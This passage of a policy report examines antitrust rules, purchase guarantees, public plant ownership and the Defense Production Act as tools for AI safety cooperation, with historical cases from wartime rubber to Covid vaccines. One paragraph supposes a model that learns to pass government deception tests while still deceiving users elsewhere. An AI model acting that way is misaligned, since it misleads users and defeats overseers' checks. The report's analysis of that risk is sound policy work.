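More than eight months is also a long time in AI. Felstead cites measurements suggesting that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would have doubled about twice between the 2020 delegation and FEMA's first plan. The government could shorten the process for AI by publishing its rules and drafting an agreement before an emergency.

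It would still need a president willing to make the finding. A threat to power grids from AI-assisted hackers might persuade Trump, but a warning about losing control of AI probably wouldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

### The dispute over an AI exemption

Companies had less guidance than usual when the argument began. Until December 2024, Justice Department and FTC guidelines described the kinds of collaboration between competitors that the agencies would normally not challenge. For instance, a joint research project was generally safe if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside it. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines that month. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, according to the Competitive Enterprise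 Institute (2026), a free-market group that wants the new guidelines to protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Other commenters asked for more general protection. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the agencies to restore and expand the safe harbours. According to aicentral, the center proposed protecting research collaborations whose members have a combined market share of no more than 25%. That would help small developers more than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which together probably have a much larger share.

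*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes that an exchange of information be presumed lawful if the information is routine, old enough and combined with other companies' data. The proposal builds on a former rule for healthcare surveys, which required data to be at least three months old. These conditions work for wages and prices but poorly for safety warnings, which are most useful when they are new and identify the model at fault.

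Supporters of clearer rules argue that legal uncertainty already prevents useful work. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their own lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of cooperation on security. Lawfare published a proposal for safe harbours that makes a similar argument. This evidence comes largely from companies that would benefit from looser rules, and it doesn't show how much cooperation they have given up. The Frontier Model Forum's members did eventually agree to share warnings.

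In April, before the dispute became prominent, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, sounded open to change. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as willing to consider "creative solutions", as long as the division could still stop unlawful collaboration.

Amodei's September essay made a technical question about guidelines a matter of public debate. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he wanted the government to mediate between developers, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, however, thought the three companies needed no waiver for their current talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and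 Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reports that he compared the talks with safety work between rival airlines and aircraft makers.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's talks seem to have been about safety practices, which existing law mostly permits, while Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate how fast they build AI.

Most antitrust officials who spoke that month were sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep smaller ones out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, by then head of the antitrust division, thought the current framework could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter,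 who had led the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

Officials from both parties therefore largely agreed, which is a good reason to think that sharing warnings is lawful. Their assurances are less useful to a company that fears a private lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. A friendly meeting with Woodward wouldn't have prevented the suit. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs didn't object to each company slowing on its own. Their evidence includes the public replies in which the other companies' leaders supported Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs will have to show that those replies amounted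 to an agreement, and praise for an essay may not be enough, but the companies must pay lawyers even if they win.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The proposal would go further than the 2015 Act by covering biological threats, but it would not let companies agree to slow down.

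Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October some companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse. Some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

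Guidance has much wider support than an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought review letters or new guidance would help, and one asked for prompt replies. Another warned against letting agencies balance safety against competition, because officials would then be asked to consider other social goals too. The Justice Department had reportedly been considering AI guidance since September but apparently hadn't issued any by early December.

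Guidance would probably be enough for shared warnings and joint testing. It can't do much to protect an agreement to slow down, since a private plaintiff could still sue and a court could still apply the per se rule. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified abilities. A company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its rivals, so it needs no exemption, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

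### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave some competition in place. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide sales if they are wrong.

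Joint research between competitors is generally exempt if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and they meet further conditions, such as sharing access to the results. A larger group can still qualify under the four conditions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also treat a technical standard as normally safe if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, outsiders get access on fair terms and nobody has to comply. SAFA could meet most of these conditions, but a standards body with real power to enforce its rules would fail the last one and need a fuller assessment.

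The Commission can give informal guidance, and did so quickly in the pandemic, sending a comfort letter on 8 April 2020 to generic drug makers that wanted to coordinate supplies of hospital medicines. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had discussed the technology at regular technical meetings, and the Commission accepted that some of these meetings were legitimate.

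European officials have given little sign that they would welcome an agreement among companies to slow AI development. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief described competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American waiver or section 708 agreement would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would need to satisfy the Commission separately.

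## Purchase guarantees, shared costs and government-owned plants

Antitrust permission lets rival firms work together, but it doesn't give them a reason to spend money. A firm may fear that nobody will buy what it makes, that its new plant will stand idle once an emergency is over, or that a rival will copy its methods. A government can take on much of this risk without compelling firms to act, by promising to buy the output, owning the plant itself, or paying for research on condition that all the firms may use the results.

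Suppose a company is considering a plant that would cost $100 million and has a 90% chance of working. If it works, there is a 50% chance that the company will find customers, in which case it collects $160 million after running costs. Otherwise it can only sell the site and machinery for $20 million. The government could offer a purchase guarantee, promising to buy the output of a working plant that has no other customers, at a price that leaves the company with $130 million altogether. Or it could pay for the plant, keep whatever the plant earns, and give the company a $10 million fee for running it.

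| Outcome | Chance | No public money | Purchase guarantee | Government-owned plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant works, customers appear | 45% | gains $60 million | gains $60 million | gains $10 million |
| Plant works, no customers | 45% | loses $80 million | gains $30 million | gains $10 million |
| Plant doesn't work | 10% | loses $80 million | loses $80 million | gains $10 million |
| Average | | loses $17 million | gains $32.5 million | gains $10 million |

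The company won't build the plant without public money. The purchase guarantee is enough to get it to build, although the company still loses $80 million if the plant doesn't work. Government ownership removes that risk too, but it gives the company less reason to make the plant work, because the company gets the same fee either way.

This guarantee is more generous than it needs to be. If no customers appear, the government pays the company $110 million, which makes the expected cost $49.5 million. About $38 million would have been enough for the company to break even, but a government rarely knows a company's odds well enough to offer the smallest payment that would work. Owning the plant would cost the government $27 million on average. These figures are based on the assumption that the government has no use for the output, which is too pessimistic for a country short of rubber or vaccine.

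### Synthetic rubber: the slow start

In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). The US needed rubber for tyres, aircraft and tanks, and had barely begun to make a synthetic substitute.

Industry had offered to start earlier. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to Buna S, a German synthetic rubber suitable for tyres. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959) recounts that in January 1940 Standard proposed a company owned jointly with the tyre makers, in which it would keep 51% of the common stock. The military's supply planners sent an encouraging letter but offered no money. Standard dropped the plan three months later, ostensibly because it feared an antitrust case. Solo considered the plan the only real prospect of a privately developed synthetic rubber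 industry.

Officials then tried a purchase guarantee. In August 1940 a government committee recommended building plants that could make 100,000 tons a year, for about $100 million. Jesse Jones, who oversaw the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, cut this to 40,000 tons. Under his terms, as described in American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, each company would bid a fixed price per pound, and the government would buy the rubber at that price and resell it at the price of natural rubber. The government would also finance up to 75% of the construction cost.

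The bids came in higher than officials had hoped. In February 1941 Jones cancelled the scheme, saying he didn't want to spend public money on expensive plants except in an extraordinary emergency. With a guarantee, the government can learn what a product will cost before anyone has built anything, and Jones, a banker by background, objected to the price. He also believed the country had enough natural rubber for three years, a belief Field considers indefensible on any ordinary assumptions.

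Under pressure from other officials, Jones agreed in May 1941 to more generous terms for the companies. The government would pay for the plants and own them. Companies would lease them for $1 a year, run them at the government's expense and sell the rubber to the government at negotiated prices. About 95% of peak wartime output came from plants financed this way, according to American Affairs.

The owner was the Defense Plant Corporation, which Jones's agency had set up in August 1940. Many manufacturers had spent the 1930s with more factories than they could use, and they didn't want to own even more when the war ended. The corporation paid for the land, buildings and machines and leased them to a company, often with an option to buy. It financed about 2,300 projects during the war, including aircraft and aluminium plants. A sister company, Rubber Reserve, signed the contracts to run the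 rubber plants.

Even then, the programme moved slowly. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had begun to build a plant for butadiene, the gas that makes up about three-quarters of Buna S. Within months, the government raised its target from 40,000 tons a year to more than 800,000.

### Sharing patents and recipes

No single company had all the patents and know-how the industry needed. In December 1941 the Attorney General approved a plan that let the companies pool their patents without breaking antitrust law. The government agreed to pay a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound of butadiene, or about $1.4 million a year at 1944 output, and left the companies to divide it. In 1943 Standard let the government grant free licences for Buna S to every company that helped the war programme and offered similar licences in return.

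The pool settled who could use a patent, but it worked less well as a way of sharing knowledge. Solo argues that the butadiene agreement discouraged companies from adopting one another's methods. A company that switched to a rival's better process might owe the rival part of the royalty, and it would not profit from the lower production cost because the government was paying the costs anyway.

Companies also had to send requests for technical information through a single part-time adviser, who settled patent disputes as well and helped run a research institute in Pittsburgh. A company could request data only if it already knew that a rival had it, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Committees of a few large companies exchanged information more easily. The four biggest tyre makers, for example, shared their methods for mixing synthetic rubber, but smaller companies didn't get them until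 September 1942.

Rubber Reserve insisted on rights to inventions from research it paid for, so no company could use publicly funded inventions to shut out the others. By 1953 the industry was selling ninety varieties of Buna S. That is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the programme, although it was eight years after the war.

### The Baruch committee and the results

By the summer of 1942 the programme had many opponents. Farm-state politicians wanted the government to make butadiene from grain alcohol instead of petroleum, and in July Congress voted to create a separate agency to do it. President Roosevelt vetoed the bill on 6 August. He asked the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT to review the programme, and they reported 35 days later.

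Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, warned that without immediate action the United States faced "a military and a civilian collapse". They calculated that the country would need 211,000 tons of synthetic rubber by January 1944 just to meet essential demand. They found that several agencies had overlapping authority over a programme costing more than $600 million, and that none of them had a recognised group of independent technical experts. Their main recommendations were a single administrator with full authority, a proper technical staff, petrol rationing to save tyres, and no more substitutions in the plan. Within days, Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railway president, as rubber director.

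Polymer Science Learning Center gives the output of Buna S, which the government had renamed GR-S:

| Year | GR-S output (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Deliveries in 1943 were 46% of the 400,000 tons that Baruch's committee had expected if construction kept to schedule. The committee had also warned that a four-month delay would bring output below 200,000 tons, which is roughly what happened. Solo counts every kind of synthetic rubber and compares the 217,235 tons delivered in 1943 with the 596,000 tons the committee had called for.

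The plants that made butadiene from petroleum caused much of the shortfall. Oil companies had drawn up the original plan, and they preferred a process that would give them a market for refinery by-products after the war. The petroleum process was also new and difficult to operate. Plants that used a simpler process to make butadiene from alcohol supplied about 82% of it in 1943, and some eventually ran at more than twice their rated capacity. The oil companies were right that petroleum would be cheaper in the long run, and by 1945 butadiene cost 10.5 cents a pound from petroleum and 41 cents from alcohol. But the government needed rubber in 1943, and it had no technical staff able to weigh early delivery against a low price.

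In 1944 the problem reversed, and unused synthetic rubber piled up because most products also needed some natural rubber and stocks of it were running down. Solo thinks the government built far more petroleum capacity than the war required.

Besides money, the programme depended on priority access to valves, pumps, steel and other scarce supplies. It usually had this priority, so other war industries had to wait. Officials responsible for aviation fuel, who needed much of the same equipment, resented this and sometimes got their way.

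On a generous reading, public ownership got rivals to build an industry that none of them would have built alone. Firestone produced the first bale from a government plant in April 1942, eleven months after Jones agreed to finance the plants, although large quantities took about two years longer. The 51 plants cost around $700 million to build and about $2 million a day to run. Stockpiling natural rubber was no longer an option after Japan took Singapore, but Field estimates that buying and storing an equivalent amount before the war would have cost $780 million, compared with about $2.2 billion for building the plants and running them for two years.

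### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the US health and defence departments began working together on Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). A vaccine company normally finishes its trials before it pays for large-scale production, since most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid companies to start production during the trials. If filling the first hundred million vials takes four months, a company that starts early enough can have them ready when the trial succeeds, though it has to discard them if the trial fails.

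The programme also backed several candidates at once. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, all six would fail only 12% of the time, compared with 70% for a single candidate. Similar vaccines tend to fail for similar reasons, so their chances aren't independent. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that officials reduced this problem by choosing vaccines that provoke an immune response in different ways. They backed two candidates for each of three technologies.

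| Company | Technology | First large order | Doses | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | 100 million | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | messenger RNA | $1.53 billion | 100 million | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | $1 billion | 100 million | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | viral vector | up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | never |
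| Novavax | protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | protein | up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | never |

These orders came to about $9.4 billion. The prices per dose aren't comparable, because some orders also paid for trials and factories, and Moderna had separately received almost $1 billion for development. More than half the money was for the three vaccines that American regulators authorised late or not at all. Officials could defend that spending on the grounds that they couldn't know in advance which vaccines would work.

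Pfizer's contract was the closest to a pure purchase guarantee. The company paid for its own development and factories, and the government owed it nothing until it delivered authorised doses. The government also paid for development at Moderna, a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market. Both companies had a vaccine within about seven months of the programme's launch. Pfizer could afford to lose the money, and its German partner BioNTech had a large grant from its own government, so the result doesn't show that a guarantee alone would have been enough for Moderna.

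Companies also saved time in the trials. GAO reports that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Testing a vaccine in tens of thousands of people still took months, and no contract could remove the wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

Manufacturers produced doses more slowly than officials had promised. In June 2020 the government said it aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. It later changed the wording to require only the "initial doses" by then. By December, officials were promising 40 million doses by the end of the year, but they had distributed only about 12 million when the year ended. At the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they owed by 31 March.

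They caught up quickly, and Moderna shipped its hundred-millionth dose two days before the deadline. Johnson & Johnson's contract called for 12 million doses by the end of February, but it had only about 4 million ready. A contractor in Baltimore then ruined about 15 million more by contaminating them with an ingredient of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which it was making in the same plant. The government had encouraged that arrangement by reserving the plant for several vaccines at once.

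### How voluntary Warp Speed was

Warp Speed, often cited as proof that money and goodwill are enough, also involved some compulsion. Vaccine companies such as Pfizer and Moderna signed their contracts voluntarily, but their suppliers had less choice. GAO notes that agencies took steps to require contractors to prioritise supplies for vaccine production. The agencies did this by placing priority ratings under the Defense Production Act on the vaccine companies' contracts, and the ratings carried over to the companies' orders for materials such as filters and chemicals.

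Ratings mattered because so many factories needed the same materials. One vaccine plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Pfizer, the company that had taken the least public money, reportedly had no rating at first, but it also wanted the government to use its compulsory powers on its behalf. In December 2020 it got government help obtaining scarce ingredients as part of a deal for another 100 million doses.

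These powers disadvantaged some people outside the programme. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of its drug for a disease that can damage eyesight, because the manufacturer had to make Covid vaccine first. Patients waited several months for normal supplies to return.

Ratings probably affected how fast companies could produce vaccine more than whether they took part. Ratings can't create a material that nobody makes, and when every vaccine maker has one, officials still have to choose among them. The programme is good evidence for combining public money with limited compulsion, but it can't show how the companies would have managed with the money alone.

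### A guarantee for pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to improve the supply of vaccine. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* describes the pledge's design.

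They used an advance market commitment, a purchase guarantee in which donors add to the price that poor countries pay for a product. The economist Michael Kremer suggested the idea in 2000. In 2005, a working group recommended a fund of about $3 billion, twice the size of the eventual pilot, according to a literature review by Knowledge Portal.

A company that joined promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion, which the donors paid as an extra $3.50 on its early doses. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. For the remaining eight years or so, the company had to keep supplying doses at no more than $3.50 each,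 without the extra payment.

The donors guaranteed much less about quantity. They promised to buy only 20% of a company's yearly supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. After that, the company's sales depended on how much vaccine poor countries ordered. The company therefore still bore part of the risk that nobody would buy, although the high early price helped pay for its factory.

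GSK and Pfizer each agreed in March 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, and the first children received the vaccine that December, almost four years after the pledge. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and estimated that about 700,000 lives had been saved.

It's much less certain how many of those lives the commitment saved. GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines in late-stage development in 2007, and European regulators had approved both by the end of 2009, before either company signed. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors were subsidizing two very profitable companies for products they would have made anyway. The money had low additionality, in the sense used earlier for computing pledges.

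Supporters reply that the main problem was supplying poorer countries, not inventing the vaccine. A company could have sold a small amount to rich countries at a high price and built no capacity for anyone else. Kremer and his co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that the pneumococcal vaccine reached children in poor countries faster. But the vaccines also had different manufacturers and supply problems, and comparing two products can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the money. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends further checks on the estimates.

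The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, won World Health Organization approval in December 2019 and sold for as little as $2 a dose. The promised market may have encouraged the institute to develop it, but so may research support from the Gates Foundation. The commitment probably increased production capacity more than it increased invention. That is still encouraging for AI facilities, where the main difficulty is often persuading someone to build what engineers already know how to design.

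### What a buyer could specify in AI safety

A purchase guarantee needs a test that the buyer and the seller can both use to check whether the seller has delivered. American regulators wanted a Covid vaccine to be at least 50% effective in a large trial, and the companies knew this before the trials ended. Rubber factories had to meet uniform specifications, and from 1943 NIST helped to standardise the physical and chemical tests, so the government could show when a batch was too weak.

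A testing centre for AI models can be specified almost as well. A government could promise to buy 40 weeks of testing a year for five years, at $1 million a week, from any centre that meets three conditions. The centre must run the largest models on the market, start within ten days of a request, and keep the models' weights safe from a team of hired attackers. The promise would be worth $200 million, and a centre that failed a condition would get nothing. A similar contract for a secured data centre could specify the number of chips and an opening date.

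The specification would have to change with the technology. A children's vaccine that works today will probably work in five years, but a centre built for this year's models may be too small for those released two years later. The contract could define the required capacity by the largest models available at the time of each test. That protects the buyer but brings back some risk for the builder, who can't know how many chips it will have to add. The government could share that risk by paying part of the cost of each expansion.

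Much safety research has no comparable test. Suppose a government offered $500 million for a training method that stops models from deceiving people. A developer could train its model to pass the government's tests, but the model might still deceive users in situations the tests didn't cover. A stricter test would help, but researchers don't yet agree on one that would justify the payment. Grants suit this work better because they pay researchers for a reasonable attempt, as Warp Speed did when it paid for Moderna's trials.

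Some research tools fall in between. A buyer could hide flaws in a set of models and promise to pay for a tool that finds at least 90% of them with few false alarms. The buyer knows where the flaws are, so it can score the result. But it still wouldn't know whether the tool could find flaws that nobody had planted.

Existing proposals have mostly applied these ideas to other technologies. In 2021 the Belfer Center suggested advance market commitments for climate technology, computing and self-driving vehicles. In November 2025 the British government offered to spend up to £100 million as a first customer for AI chips from British start-ups, if the chips meet a performance standard. Chips suit such a contract well because their speed and power use can be measured.

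Safety proposals tend to call for a public institution instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends a dedicated, well-funded national body to assess models and coordinate emergency responses. It says the government should start setting up highly secure computing before it needs the full capacity, because the work takes a long time. A purchase guarantee could help by giving a private builder enough confidence to order chips and electrical equipment early.

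## What compulsory powers add

A valid government order can legally require a company to do what it would refuse to do even for a generous purchase guarantee. Operation Warp Speed used both, with contracts for vaccine companies and rated orders for their suppliers. An order can also help when each firm would give something up only if its rivals did so at the same time.

### The parts of the Defense Production Act

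Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Four of its seven titles expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit. Without the requisition power, a president can't use the Act to seize a company's data centre. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three remaining titles.

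| Title | What the government can do | Possible use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| I | make suppliers accept defence orders and fill them first; allocate scarce materials | move a testing laboratory up a supplier's queue |
| III | lend, guarantee loans, subsidise, buy or promise to buy | help pay for a plant that makes scarce equipment |
| VII | collect information, approve agreements between firms, recruit a reserve of executives | require developers to report test results |

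Under Title I, the president need only judge that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To allocate a material in the civilian market, which means deciding how much each user gets, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship for civilian buyers. Officials hardly used allocation between the end of the Cold War and 2020, when they restricted exports of masks and gloves.

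Title III is voluntary for companies, which can refuse the money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 financial year, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix any one shortage normally need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in an emergency.

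President Biden used Title VII in a 2023 executive order to require AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked that order at the start of his second term. Title VII also contains section 708, through which firms that cooperate can obtain an antitrust defence.

### One rated order

Suppose the Energy Department needs a large transformer for a national laboratory. The manufacturer builds one a month and has twelve orders waiting, all from electricity companies, so a new customer would normally get its transformer in month thirteen.

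The department marks its order "DO", the lower of two ratings, and states a delivery date in month four. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders but behind "DX" orders. The manufacturer normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order. If it can't meet the date, it must reject the order but offer the earliest date it can manage. It may refuse if it doesn't make the product, or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. It may not charge the government more than it charges other customers.

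If the manufacturer accepts, it puts the same rating on its order to a steel mill so that the special steel it needs arrives in time. The mill must serve the manufacturer before its unrated customers and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. No official has to know which grade of steel a transformer needs, because each company in the chain already knows what to buy. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Section 707 of the Act protects companies that comply, so customers whose orders arrive late generally can't collect damages.

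The laboratory gets its transformer nine months sooner, and nine electricity companies each wait a month longer. The factory still builds twelve transformers a year, so priority helps only if officials withhold it from most buyers. If ten agencies placed rated orders at once, the last would get its transformer in month thirteen, no sooner than an ordinary customer would have without any ratings.

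The Pentagon places around 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them routine. But a rating doesn't bind a factory abroad, which matters for AI because Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips.

### An Act with a short life

Most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress postponed the expiry from 30 September in a stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026). The postponement was uncontroversial. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that the president signed it on 2 September.

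Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but let it lapse in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during the lapse. Companies still had to carry out the rated contracts they already held. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections, including 707 and 708, never expire. Firms could therefore still seek an antitrust defence if the rest of the Act lapsed again.

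A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Unless one of those conditions already applied, a president would have to declare an emergency before using priority ratings for an AI testing centre. The Senate had no matching bill by August.

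The last two extensions of the Act were parts of larger laws, one on defence policy and one on government spending. In mid-November, after an election that will give Democrats control of both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the prospects of this year's defence and spending bills as uncertain. Another short extension seems most likely, which makes the Act an awkward basis for a programme that needs five years of steady support.

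### The railways in 1917

On 11 April 1917, five days after the United States entered the First World War, the heads of nearly 700 railways pledged to run their lines as a single national system. Five railway presidents formed a committee, soon known as the Railroads' War Board, to direct it.

The board was fairly successful at first. It persuaded railways to cancel passenger trains, load freight cars more fully and send empty cars to competitors that needed them. Freight traffic, measured in tons multiplied by miles, was about 9% higher in 1917 than in the already busy year before, although the railways had bought little new equipment.

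By autumn, however, loaded cars were backing up for long distances from the eastern ports. The board could only ask railways for help, and it had no money to compensate them. A crowded railway that handed $1 million of coal traffic to a rival with a clear line helped the country but lost $1 million. The railways could have solved this by pooling their earnings, but a law of 1887 forbade it. When the eastern companies began pooling tracks and equipment in late November, the Attorney General questioned whether that was legal.

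The government caused much of the congestion itself. The Army, the Navy and the agency building merchant ships all put priority tags on their own freight, and nobody limited the total. At one point about 85% of the freight on the Pennsylvania Railroad's Pittsburgh division had priority. Agencies also sent goods to ports that had no ships ready to take them, so the goods sat in the freight cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways' prices, had refused most of the increase they had requested, while wages and coal prices were rising.

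President Wilson announced on 26 December that the government would take control of the railways two days later, with Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. The government guaranteed each railway its average income over the previous three years, so a company no longer lost money when it gave traffic to another. Officials began to require permits for shipments to crowded places, which kept freight from leaving until somebody could unload it. They also raised freight rates by about a quarter.

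Freight traffic grew by only about another 3% in 1918, and federal control of the railroads cost the Treasury more than $1 billion by the time it ended in 1920. McAdoo's administration probably did more to speed up urgent freight than to increase the total amount carried.

The War Board's failure is weaker evidence against voluntary cooperation than it appears, because the government had denied the railways the legal permission and higher prices that it soon gave itself. But even with both, a committee of railway presidents couldn't have stopped the Army from marking everything urgent.

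### The car makers, 1940 to 1942

In May 1940, President Roosevelt recruited William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help organise defence production. Car companies accepted military work willingly. In August, for example, Chrysler agreed to run a new government-owned tank plant near Detroit, and it had built its first tank by April 1941.

They also kept making cars. American factories produced about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, slightly more than in 1940. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 aircraft a day. The companies replied that few of their machines were suitable. Car sales were also strong, and a company that converted its plants when the others did not would have lost customers to them.

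In April 1941 the US car industry agreed to cut production by about 20% from August. Officials then imposed deeper cuts. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December, they froze sales of new cars on 1 January 1942, and on 20 January the War Production Board ordered companies to stop making them. The last civilian cars left the factories around 10 February, and companies made about 223,000 that year. The industry later made roughly a fifth of the country's military equipment by value.

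Historians disagree about how much credit the companies deserve. In *Freedom's Forge* (2012), Arthur Herman praises business leaders such as Knudsen. He argues that companies needed time to design tools and build plants, so the slow months of 1940 and 1941 made the later output possible. In *Destructive Creation* (2016), Mark Wilson emphasises public investment, government-owned factories and close official control, and argues that business leaders later played these down to claim the credit.

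Both accounts fit some of the evidence. Ford began building its huge bomber plant at Willow Run in spring 1941, long before the order to stop making cars, and didn't reach full production until 1944. An earlier ban couldn't have produced finished bombers in 1941. But public money paid for both that plant and Chrysler's, so neither shows what the car makers would have built at their own expense.

An earlier ban would have saved materials. At five tyres a car, the 1941 models used about 19 million tyres shortly before Japan cut off the rubber supply. Workers drove many of those cars to war factories for the next four years, so the materials weren't all wasted, but the country could have managed with fewer cars.

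The order's main advantage was that it applied to every company at once. No car maker lost sales to another by stopping production, and none had to propose a joint cut in output, which antitrust law would normally forbid. The order also freed workers, steel and factory floors when the military had contracts and designs ready to use them, whereas a year earlier more of them would have been left idle.

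### Ventilators in 2020

In March 2020, officials feared hospitals would run out of ventilators for Covid-19 patients. General Motors knew how to buy parts and run a factory, and a small company called Ventec already had a ventilator design.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | General Motors and Ventec announce that they are working together |
| 27 March | the companies announce production in Kokomo, Indiana; Trump orders the use of the Defense Production Act |
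| 8 April | the health department signs a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators |
| 17 April | the first ventilators reach hospitals |
| end of August | the companies complete the contract |

Trump ordered the health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept contracts and give them priority. The order didn't start the project, because the company had already been preparing for at least a week. Trump accused it of wasting time and asking for too much money, but officials had themselves been hesitating over the price.

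The order may have sped up the contract, which followed twelve days later and set the number of machines the government would buy, at about $16,300 each. The rating also gave General Motors a stronger claim on parts. Ventec's machine had roughly 700 of them, and other ventilator makers were looking for similar components. On 2 April the president signed another order to help six of those makers get supplies.

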